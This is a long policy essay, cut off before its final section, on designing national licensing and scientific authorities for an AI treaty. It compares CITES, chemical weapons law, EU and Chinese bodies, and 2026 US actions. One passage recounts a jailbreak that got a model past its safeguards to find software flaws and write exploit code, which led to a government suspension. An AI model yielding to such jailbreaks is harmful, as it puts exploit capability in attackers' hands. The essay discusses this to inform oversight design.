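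This is partly because of how governments wrote their laws. Some copied the list of chemicals into a statute or regulation, which legislators or officials must amend whenever the list changes. Others referred to the convention's own list, so changes to it can take effect without a new vote. The choice would matter far more for AI, because the compute thresholds in treaty drafts are expected to be revised at least once a year. A country that copied the first threshold into its statutes could easily end up enforcing a number that the other parties had abandoned several revisions earlier.

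Many of the countries without full chemical weapons laws probably have little chemical industry, and their governments may see no urgency. Most countries also have no company that trains advanced AI models, but a developer that wanted to avoid permits could rent a data centre in one of them. An AI treaty therefore could not safely ignore these countries.

### Article 26 of the Council of Europe convention

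The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only adopted AI treaty with a duty of this kind. Article 26 obliges each party to establish or designate "one or more effective mechanisms to oversee compliance" with the convention. The mechanisms must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. If a party has several, it must help them cooperate where practicable. Each party must also encourage its mechanisms to work with the country's existing human rights bodies.

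This is stronger on independence and resources than anything in the text of CITES or the Chemical Weapons Convention. But "mechanism" is a much looser word than "authority". A party could use its data protection regulator, an ombudsman, a new AI agency or some mixture of these. That flexibility makes sense in a human rights treaty, because an AI system that wrongly refuses someone a welfare payment and one that misidentifies a suspect may fall under different regulators.

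The same flexibility would cause trouble in a permit system. Unlike the Cartagena Protocol, Article 26 does not require parties to give one another the name and address of the body they have chosen, so a foreign regulator with an urgent question might not know whom to call. It also does not require anyone to approve an AI system in advance or to obtain a technical opinion before acting. Within two years of joining, each party must report to the others on how it applies the convention, and they may first learn how its oversight works from that report.

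Oversight mechanisms under Article 26 check each party's obligations only in the form in which that party has put them into effect. Overseers in the EU will have the AI Act's detailed duties to enforce. Ukraine has not named any specific measures for companies, so its overseer could have very little to check, even if it is fully independent.

The EU AI Act's designation clause is considerably more exact. It obliges each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk systems. Several governments missed the deadline of 2 August 2025, even though the EU can take member states to court, a power almost no treaty body has.

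### What the AI treaty drafts ask of national bodies

Proposals for stricter AI treaties describe in detail what states must prevent, but give much less detail about who inside each state would prevent it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. A developer in the regulated range would have to show that it follows suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft does not identify which office would review this evidence.

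The draft's other duties leave the same gap. Governments would have to report where large concentrations of advanced chips are, protect whistleblowers, and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model. These jobs need trained staff, and the emergency plans need someone with the legal power to order a company to stop. The draft provides for all this only through a general duty to take "appropriate measures" for enforcement and build the necessary infrastructure. It also drew on a 2023 proposal for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, but it did not adopt the National Authority from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

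The draft would also set up an emergency hotline between national leaders. At their summit on 24 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish an AI hotline for accidents and emergencies, according to the international lawyer Lee (2026) in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*. Lee thinks such emergency safeguards may be the most that rival governments can agree on for now. A hotline is useful only if the offices at each end can act on a call. If an American official calls about a model that has broken into a foreign power grid, someone in Beijing must be able to find the developer and have its servers shut down, and American officials must be able to do the same when Beijing calls.

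Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) give more attention to national licensing in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for a Canadian think tank. They propose a broad convention with supplementary treaties, called protocols, on particular problems. Their safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules. Developers and users of systems in the second tier would need a licence, which a national regime could grant under common international standards. Conditions could include an outside safety evaluation and security good enough to stop determined thieves from stealing the model's weights. National regimes could not license systems in the two highest tiers. One of these tiers would be reserved for a joint international laboratory, and the other would be banned until safety methods improved.

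An international agency would accredit the national or other organisations that license and audit developers. Accreditation would avoid a weakness of the chemical weapons regime, where a government can meet the requirement for a National Authority just by naming one, however few staff it has. The agency would also license and audit developers in countries without an accredited body, so a small state would not have to hire a team of model testers.

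The plan does not separate management and scientific authorities as CITES does. The same accredited organisation could examine a developer and then license it, and the main scientific assessment of risk would come from an international commission. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose no rule separating the licensing body from ministries that promote AI. They present their list of state duties as a starting point for further research and negotiation, and a later draft could easily add such a rule.

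In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the best available form for an AI treaty. Such a convention usually sets out general aims and leaves firm obligations to later protocols. They warn that many earlier framework conventions have been ineffective, so they propose a hybrid with a wide scope. On issues where states already agree, it would include firm obligations and means of carrying them out from the start.

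A duty to designate national bodies would be a good candidate for those early obligations. Several governments have already created AI Safety Institutes, so the duty would formalise something many states already have. Placing it in the convention rather than a later protocol would also bind every member of the convention, not just those that joined the protocol.

Villalobos and Maas also criticize many proposals for AI institutions for relying on loose comparisons with existing ones and skipping the details of treaty design. This criticism matters when borrowing clauses from older treaties, because a nuclear regulator can draw on decades of operating experience and agreed methods for testing a reactor, while the methods for testing an AI model still change from year to year. Well-drafted clauses can secure an AI authority's powers and budget, but they cannot provide the scientific methods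 it lacks.

### An illustrative clause

The following article is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes that the treaty has a secretariat and defines its covered activities elsewhere.

> **National authorities**
>
> 1. Each Party shall designate at least one management authority and at least one scientific authority. By the day this treaty takes effect for it, the Party shall send the secretariat the authorities' names, contact details and areas of responsibility.
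> 2. The management authority may permit a covered activity only after the scientific authority has concluded, in a written risk finding, that the risk is acceptable.
> 3. National law shall empower the scientific authority to obtain information from developers and test their models. It shall empower the management authority to inspect premises, refuse or withdraw permits, stop unlawful activity and impose penalties.
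> 4. Each authority shall have its own budget, sufficient for its work. Neither may promote the AI industry, or take instructions on a particular case from a body that does.
> 5. Changes to the treaty's list of covered activities shall apply in national law automatically or, where the constitution prevents this, within 180 days.
> 6. Both authorities shall be reachable at all times. The scientific authority may report a serious danger directly to the secretariat.
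> 7. Each Party shall publish a yearly report on permits granted and refused, risk findings, staff and spending.
> 8. Each Party shall pass the laws this article requires within 12 months of joining and send copies to the secretariat. Until it does, other Parties shall not accept its permits.

The names "management authority" and "scientific authority" and the order of decisions come from CITES. The clause also makes written findings compulsory, which CITES does not. The phrase "at least one" follows CITES and the Cartagena Protocol, and would let a country use one scientific authority for biological risks and another for hacking. The treaty or national law would then have to settle whose finding prevails when a model poses both risks.

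The clause spells out legal powers because the chemical weapons figures show how many governments name an office and do nothing more. It gives scientists the power to test models and permit officers the power to impose penalties, so that a developer's engineers can discuss a flaw with the testers without talking to the people who set the fines. The two groups would still have to share some information, especially if the testers found that a developer had lied.

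Separate budgets make it harder for a management authority to pressure scientists whose findings delay a popular project. The clause doesn't specify whether developers pay fees. Fees would save taxpayers money, but only a few companies train the largest models, and an authority that depended on their payments might hesitate to turn those companies down. A government that charges fees could send them to the treasury and fund the authorities from general taxation.

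The ban on promoting the industry adapts the separation rule in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The treaty would add a ban on instructing the authority in particular cases, because a regulator with its own name and offices can still take orders from an economics ministry. Authorities could still hire people who have worked for AI companies, since a total ban would exclude much of the available expertise. National law should, however, keep new recruits from handling their former employers' applications for a time.

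The rule on updates is included because 99 countries had not reported carrying out the 2019 chemical changes. Automatic updating is faster, but some constitutions do not let an international body change what counts as a crime at home. The 180 days match the time between the chemical weapons members receiving formal notice of those changes and the changes becoming binding. That is a long delay for AI, perhaps long enough for a developer to release another generation of models, so drafters might prefer a shorter period backed by temporary emergency orders.

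The right to report directly to the secretariat is based on the experience of the health focal points. Governments would probably resist it, because a scientific authority could embarrass its own ministers or reveal a security secret. Drafters could limit the right to reporting that a danger exists and what kind it is, excluding technical details that would help an attacker.

The 12-month period is as long as the extension that states could request under the amended health regulations. The penalty resembles the CITES recommendation against countries without a scientific authority, but it would be binding. Like a CITES suspension, it would have little effect on a country that does not need other countries to accept its permits. A stricter version would require each state to pass its laws before joining. That would prevent the long delays of the chemical weapons regime, but membership would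 be much smaller in the early years. The Council of Europe's convention has been slow to gain ratifications even without such a condition.

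## What the management authority would do

A CITES management authority deals with one kind of event, a shipment crossing a border. An AI management authority could intervene at several points between the sale of chips and a model's release to users, and the treaty's drafters would have to choose which of these points require a permit.

### What would need a permit

| Activity | What the permit would control | Main weakness |
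|---|---|---|
| Training run above a compute threshold | Whether the run starts, how large it is, where it happens and how well the developer guards it | Nobody yet knows what the finished model can do |
| Deployment | Who may use the model, and with what safeguards | The model already exists, so thieves can steal it and staff can use it |
| Transfer of model weights | Who may hold a copy | A file can cross a border unseen |
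| Sale or export of chips | Who can gather large amounts of computing power | The seller cannot know what the buyer will train |

A permit for the training run is the only permit that can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but officials have to base their decision on a forecast of the model's risks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested phasing in the requirement. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.

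Belfield also proposed a "release gate", at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a model. If the results were poor, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A treaty that licensed only deployment would still let a company use a dangerous model internally for months, so the two permits work best together.

A developer would need a separate permit to give a copy of a model's weights to someone else. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Publishing weights is the hardest case, because revoking the permit would not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

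Chips are the most familiar of the four, because several governments already license their export. Belfield noted that many steps of the chip supply chain are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas each good covered by joint nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

### One application, from filing to appeal

Suppose a company called Halden wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 rented chips and then sell access to it. Its country has joined a treaty that requires separate permits for training and deployment. The company, the treaty and the deadlines below are invented.

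Halden files a plan with the management authority that gives the size of the training run, the data centres, the protection for the weights and a safety case. This step fails if a company never files. Less obviously, it also fails if a company starts from an existing model and counts only the new computation, which can bring a very large project under the threshold. The treaty should therefore count all the computation that went into the final model.

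An official then has ten days to check that the file is complete. The decision period starts only once it is complete, so an understaffed or hostile office could easily stall by asking for one more document every ten days. National law could limit the office to one request for missing material.

Next the management authority refers the file to the scientific authority, which has 30 days to produce its risk finding. Officials could distort the finding by asking too narrow a question, such as one only about hacking when Halden's training data is full of virology papers. They could make this less likely by sending the scientists the whole file and letting them decide what to examine.

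Drafters must also decide what happens if the scientists don't finish their assessment in time. Under CITES, a trader can't get a permit without a scientific finding. Some American proposals for AI do the opposite and let the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. If a government hires too few testers, the CITES rule would unintentionally block new models, while the American proposals would allow them without a completed review. The CITES rule is safer, but it is fair to developers only if the scientific authority has enough staff.

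If the finding is favourable on the condition that Halden stops partway for tests, the management authority may still refuse the permit, perhaps because Halden bought some of its data illegally. If the finding were unfavourable and Halden were the country's largest AI company, ministers would probably still want the permit granted. Publishing a summary of the finding would make it harder for them to get the permit approved improperly.

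The permit allows Halden to use up to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at two named sites within six months. Halden must pause at 10²⁶ FLOP so the scientific authority can test the partly trained model, and it must report any attempted theft within a day. Inspectors can check all of these conditions, but they could not check one such as "prevent misuse", whose meaning Halden's lawyers could dispute for years.

The authority enters the permit in a register and gives it a number. The cloud company renting out the chips must see the number before it starts the job, just as Japan must see a permit before it lets in Malaysian python skins. This would restore some of the control that is lost because AI doesn't cross a border. A spy could also use the register to find where the most valuable models are being trained, so the public version should leave out the sites.

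The authority then notifies the other parties through the treaty's secretariat, giving the developer's name, the size of the run and a summary of the finding. Governments may withhold some of this on security grounds, and rivals may use the rest as industrial intelligence. If each government alone decides what is secret, the notices could contain almost no information.

During the run, inspectors visit both sites and compare the computer logs with the permit. They could miss work Halden is doing at a third site. Once training ends, Halden applies to deploy the model and goes through the same steps again. The evidence is better at this stage because the scientists can test the finished model.

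Two months after launch, an outside researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards. The management authority asks for an urgent finding and can order Halden to fix the flaw, limit who uses the model, or take it offline. It can fail by acting on a rumour or by waiting for certainty while criminals exploit the flaw.

Halden can appeal to a tribunal whose members are cleared to see secret evidence. An ordinary court case could easily outlast the model's commercial life, so the tribunal would need to decide within weeks. The suspension would normally stay in force during the appeal, so a company that won would still have lost customers.

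### Reports from cloud providers and chip sellers

The authority could not rely on developers' own accounts of their training runs. It would need reports from the companies that sell or rent out the chips, because they have less reason to understate a run. It could then compare the figures from different sources.

If each of Halden's 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and would take about 87 days to perform 3 × 10²⁶. If the cloud company reports that the chips were busy for 130 days, Halden could have performed about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above its limit. Halden might have an innocent explanation, such as chips that sat waiting for data, but inspectors would know to ask about the extra 43 days.

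*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter version called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, and a verifier checks samples, sometimes by rerunning a job. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Rerunning a job exposes trade secrets, so it would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that rival states could easily agree on one.

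Scher and Thiergart were mainly considering governments that try to deceive each other. A national authority dealing with a company on its own territory has an easier task, because it can send inspectors into the company's facilities. They observe that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

Cloud companies' customers would object to an official reading their work. Belfield suggested anonymised usage reports instead, or a system that sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

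Chip sellers would report each sale, and owners each resale, to a registry of serial numbers. Servers around the world could also help verify a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies.

Paper records are vulnerable too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. These are only allegations, but they show why an authority would want to know where chips are a year after their sale.

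The biggest threat to all these methods is training spread across many sites. If developers can link groups of around 5,000 chips into one large run, the authority will have to watch fairly small data centres as well. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff would help, because they work wherever the chips are.

### Candidates in Europe and China

In the EU, the AI Office would probably do this work. It is a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots). The national authorities that member states designate under Article 70 of the AI Act mostly oversee particular products and uses, such as hiring tools or medical devices, but they could still inspect local data centres.

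The AI Office does not issue permits. A developer can release a general-purpose model without its approval. The Office can then demand information, evaluate the model, and request changes or the model's withdrawal from the market.

A panel of outside scientists can prompt the Office to act. The Commission appointed 60 experts to it on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish their financial and other interests. A simple majority of them can send the Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the law's criteria for systemic risk. A third of them can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, though the Office may refuse.

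Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, but does not have to. This is weaker than the CITES arrangement in two ways, since the scientists give their opinion after a model is on sale and that opinion does not bind the officials. The EU could fix both weaknesses by law. It would also have to deal with the AI Office's other job of promoting European AI, which conflicts with any rule that separates regulators from promoters.

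China comes closer to a permit system for deployment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued rules on generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies wait for registration before launching, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

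Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot says, including about politics, so it differs a good deal from a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover training or internal use. As a management authority, the Cyberspace Administration would bring experience in handling large numbers of applications. It would need a scientific partner with some freedom to disagree with it, and it would have to share the work on chips and weights with the Ministry of Commerce, which handles export controls.

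### The American candidates and the June 2026 order

The United States has the most important applicants, but its system is the least settled. The Commerce Department is the natural candidate for management authority because its Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology. The department also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The bureau and the center both report to the Secretary of Commerce, much as American wildlife scientists and permit officers both belong to the Fish and Wildlife Service.

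President Trump chose different agencies in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in codes and computer networks, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

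The whole process is voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press, officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the final text expressly authorises no mandatory licence or permit. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still saw the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. In treaty terms, the order provides part of a scientific step but not the permit that should follow.

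The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process. When company representatives reviewed the draft in Washington on 4 August, the White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. It had still not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

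The administration imposed a mandatory permit on one company, the AI developer Anthropic, ten days after signing an order that ruled out such permits. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

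On the afternoon of 12 June, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

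The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this use of the Act legally doubtful. When a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power.

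The controls were reportedly imposed because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Secretary of the Treasury. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, an unnamed senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

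Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The company described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a weakness like this, developers could release almost nothing. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about Fable 5's abilities in an open letter.

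On 26 June the government let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's own tests had found that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same attack code.

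Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how to handle future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. That month OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without a formal order.

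Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. Officials may have known something they could not reveal. The government's own testers examined the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extraordinarily strong, but the government published no scientific finding before, during or after the suspension. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the suspension prevented an attack or merely deprived hundreds of millions of people of a useful tool for 19 days.

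Suspicion was worse because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser notes that a reasonable observer might see the June order as revenge, without arguing that it was. A written finding from an independent body would have helped the government too, if its case was good.

### Proposals for a review agency

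Anthropic objected to the procedure but not to the power itself. Two days before the suspension, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Several proposals followed over the next five months.

Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with fixed terms for its leaders and a protected budget. The agency would scale its remedies to the problem, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring. Fable 5 eventually received roughly this treatment, after a worldwide shutdown.

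The Atlantic Council's proposal is the closest to CITES. The Center would examine models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict one only after the Center had made a written finding. The Council warned that companies may stop disclosing information voluntarily if their disclosures can lead to a ban. This is another reason to legally require reports from cloud providers and chip sellers.

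Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, prefer government-approved private auditors and a licence based on their reports. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would make NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under a draft bill Anthropic has circulated, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

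| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | New agency, with outside validation | The same agency, subject to the courts | 30 days before release; 72 hours in an emergency |
| Atlantic Council | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Bureau of Industry and Security | Emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports them |
| Beier and MacCarthy | Approved private auditors | A government licensing body | Approval is automatic after a set period |
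| American AI Security Act | NSA | Government, if the developer does not follow NSA recommendations | 30 days, plus 30 more; developer may deploy if the government misses them |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |

Only the Atlantic Council's plan clearly assigns examination and enforcement to different government offices, though both would be part of the Commerce Department. Most of the plans also require the government to justify stopping a model, whereas a treaty modeled on CITES would put the burden of proof on the developer.

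The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed an accord under which the companies would monitor their models, check their own controls, hire outside auditors and report to a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will probably push for binding rules, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

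### The case against licensing

Delay is the most common complaint. An Economist editorial republished by Mint pointed out that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones and that anyone can download most of them. A review that took the full 60 days allowed by the American AI Security Act could use up a good part of that lead. The editorial also warned that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power and everyone else would later face a sudden jump in what AI can do.

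Time limits on licensing decisions would partly address the delays, as would testing during training, which leaves less to do at the end. The argument that these delays would help China get ahead is strong when one country licenses alone, but much weaker under a treaty that China has also joined, because Chinese developers would have to wait too. The treaty would still have to deal with models that are already free to download.

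Licensing can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because a firm with a legal department can handle a long application more easily than a start-up can. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the unpublished American review process further favors the biggest developers, who have read the rules when most open-source developers have not.

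Belfield replies that a high compute threshold applies only to companies that can already afford enormous training runs, for which the paperwork is a minor expense. Anthropic's framework also exempts developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending. This helps small firms, but a small firm could still build a dangerous model, and Beier and MacCarthy regard thresholds based only on computing power as arbitrary. Publishing the criteria would help newcomers with little risk to security, as long as the test questions stayed secret.

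The risk of political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. A president with a grudge, or a company that wants to delay a rival, might be tempted to use an office that can stop any large AI model. The June suspension began with a report from Amazon, which develops its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. Some European lawmakers share the worry and have called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

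Rasser rejects this objection, arguing that governments without a proper agency still intervene, but with less evidence and fewer limits. The June order supports that view, since it came from an administration that had just renounced licensing. But a formal agency would make intervention routine, and a determined government could fill it with loyal staff over a few years. Written findings, short orders and quick appeals would limit the damage more reliably than trusting whoever runs the agency.

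Even a well-designed licensing law would do little if the government could bypass it. Beier and MacCarthy argue that Congress must therefore hold export controls to the same standards as the new licensing system. An AI treaty would need a similar rule requiring each party to use its permit procedure whenever it restricts a model on safety grounds.

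## What the scientific authority would have to find

Every permit in an AI version of CITES would depend on a risk finding, so the treaty has to specify what question the scientific authority must answer. A non-detriment finding under CITES concerns a single kind of harm, but an AI model could cause many kinds, from an epidemic to a power cut. Governments have not agreed how likely any of these harms must be to justify refusing a permit.

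### Three ways to word the question

A model might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The scientific authority could look for evidence that the model has this ability, judge whether the risk of an epidemic stays below a set limit, or ask the developer to prove that the model is safe. A plainly harmless model might get its permit under any of these tests. The choice of test matters most when the evidence is unclear, because it determines whether doubt counts for or against granting the permit.

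If a treaty has the scientific authority look only for evidence of dangerous capability, the state bears the burden of proof, and the developer gets its permit unless the authority's testers find something wrong. This rewards weak testing, because three testers with a week will find less than fifty with three months, so they will clear more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the scientific assessment that came out of the AI summits, warns that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. Testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have few resources or little access to the model.

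The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, assumes that the state will have to prove danger and asks what proof would be enough. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be able to answer biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from an experiment that would convince any minister, such as a randomised trial with beginners in a laboratory, and working backwards to cheaper tests that are still persuasive.

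Under a set limit, the state decides how much risk it will accept, and the developer shows that its model stays below that level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has a goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI, in which an authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it applies to, and the developer would use statistical tests to show compliance. According to the paper, no major set of AI rules yet defines acceptable risk in numbers. The paper also leaves open how to govern general-purpose models, the kind a treaty would mostly cover.

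Developers' own policies do not supply the missing number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic's policy for referring to "acceptable levels" of risk without defining them. The policy also made the required safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. A treaty limit would be more useful if it stayed the same when one developer became careless.

Requiring positive proof of safety puts the whole burden on the developer. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted the global compute cap, have argued for this standard and would ideally make developers explain how a system reaches its conclusions. They concede that nobody can do this yet, so they settle for risk assessments measured against a limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single joint project to build very advanced AI, also recommends strict proof, though it acknowledges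 that a conclusive safety case may be impossible before a model exists. A treaty that demanded such proof before training would in practice ban the most advanced runs. If that is the aim, as it is for some people, the drafters should write an explicit ban and defend it.

The best reason for putting at least part of the burden of proof on developers is that they know the most about their models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who dissented in 1995 when the court declined to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that drug companies must already show that a product is safe before selling it, and that nuclear developers need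 one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

A developer that carries the burden of proof also chooses which evidence to submit, and will naturally prefer evidence that favours it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore pairs the developer's duty with public bodies skilled enough to check its claims. The most workable treaty wording appears to be one that sets a fixed limit, requires the developer to show compliance, and has the scientific authority check. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the first limits with very little data, and the choice will be partly political.

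### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues have proposed the most developed plan for giving this work to AI Safety Institutes. They call it a conditional AI safety treaty because it would stop development only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. It would ideally cover civilian and military models, whether a company or a government built them. They think it could work only if the United States and China both joined.

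The institutes would decide which models to examine. They would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it, including whether to count computation used after the main training run. They could also add other measures to the threshold. Under CITES, the parties keep the comparable power. Technical staff could probably revise the threshold much faster than a conference of governments, but they would also be deciding which companies a binding treaty covers. The proposal has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between two institutes about where to set the threshold.

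The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have "grey or white box access". Black-box access only lets a tester type requests and read the answers, as any customer can. Full white-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights, watch its internal calculations, and train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Deeper access matters because a tester who can retrain a model can find out whether a thief could remove its safeguards.

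The institutes could also demand a safety case showing that risks stay below quantified levels, which is the set-limit wording. Separate audits, which accredited private firms could carry out, would cover the developer's security and risk management. Unlike several rival proposals, the one by Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research laboratory from the rules.

After a finding of unacceptable risk, governments would have to enforce the pause. The provisions do not set out how a developer could appeal or what it would have to show before resuming.

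They also leave the burden of proof unsettled. One sentence requires the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", so the developer must persuade them. The next requires a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so they must have grounds for that finding. Testers may well be unable to reach either conclusion about a borderline model, and a final treaty text would need to specify whether training continues while they remain undecided.

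### Advisory and binding findings

A treaty could instead ask scientists for an opinion and leave the decision to officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* works this way and does not make policy recommendations. The EU scientific panel's alerts about particular models are also advisory. An advisory finding and the two binding versions differ in effect as follows.

| Scientists' conclusion | Advisory finding | Conditional AI safety treaty | Rule modelled on CITES |
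|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is acceptable | Officials decide | Development may continue | Officials may grant or refuse a permit |
| Risk is unacceptable | Officials decide | State must ensure a pause | Officials must refuse a permit |
| Evidence is unclear | Officials decide | Not settled | Officials must refuse a permit |

In both binding versions, the government must follow an unfavourable finding but not a favourable one. Under the CITES rule, a missing finding has the same effect as an unfavourable one, so the scientists' uncertainty counts against the developer.

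Governments are more likely to accept advisory findings than binding ones, and ministers have much less reason to pressure the scientists who write them. Scientists can also admit doubts without stopping a project worth billions. But advisory findings are weakest in the most important case, when a dangerous model belongs to a company the government wants to succeed.

A compromise would let officials overrule an unfavourable finding if they published their reasons within a few days. Ministers would then have to put their names to the decision. This requirement might embarrass a cautious government into waiting, but probably not one that believed it was losing the AI race.

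### What a clean test result can establish

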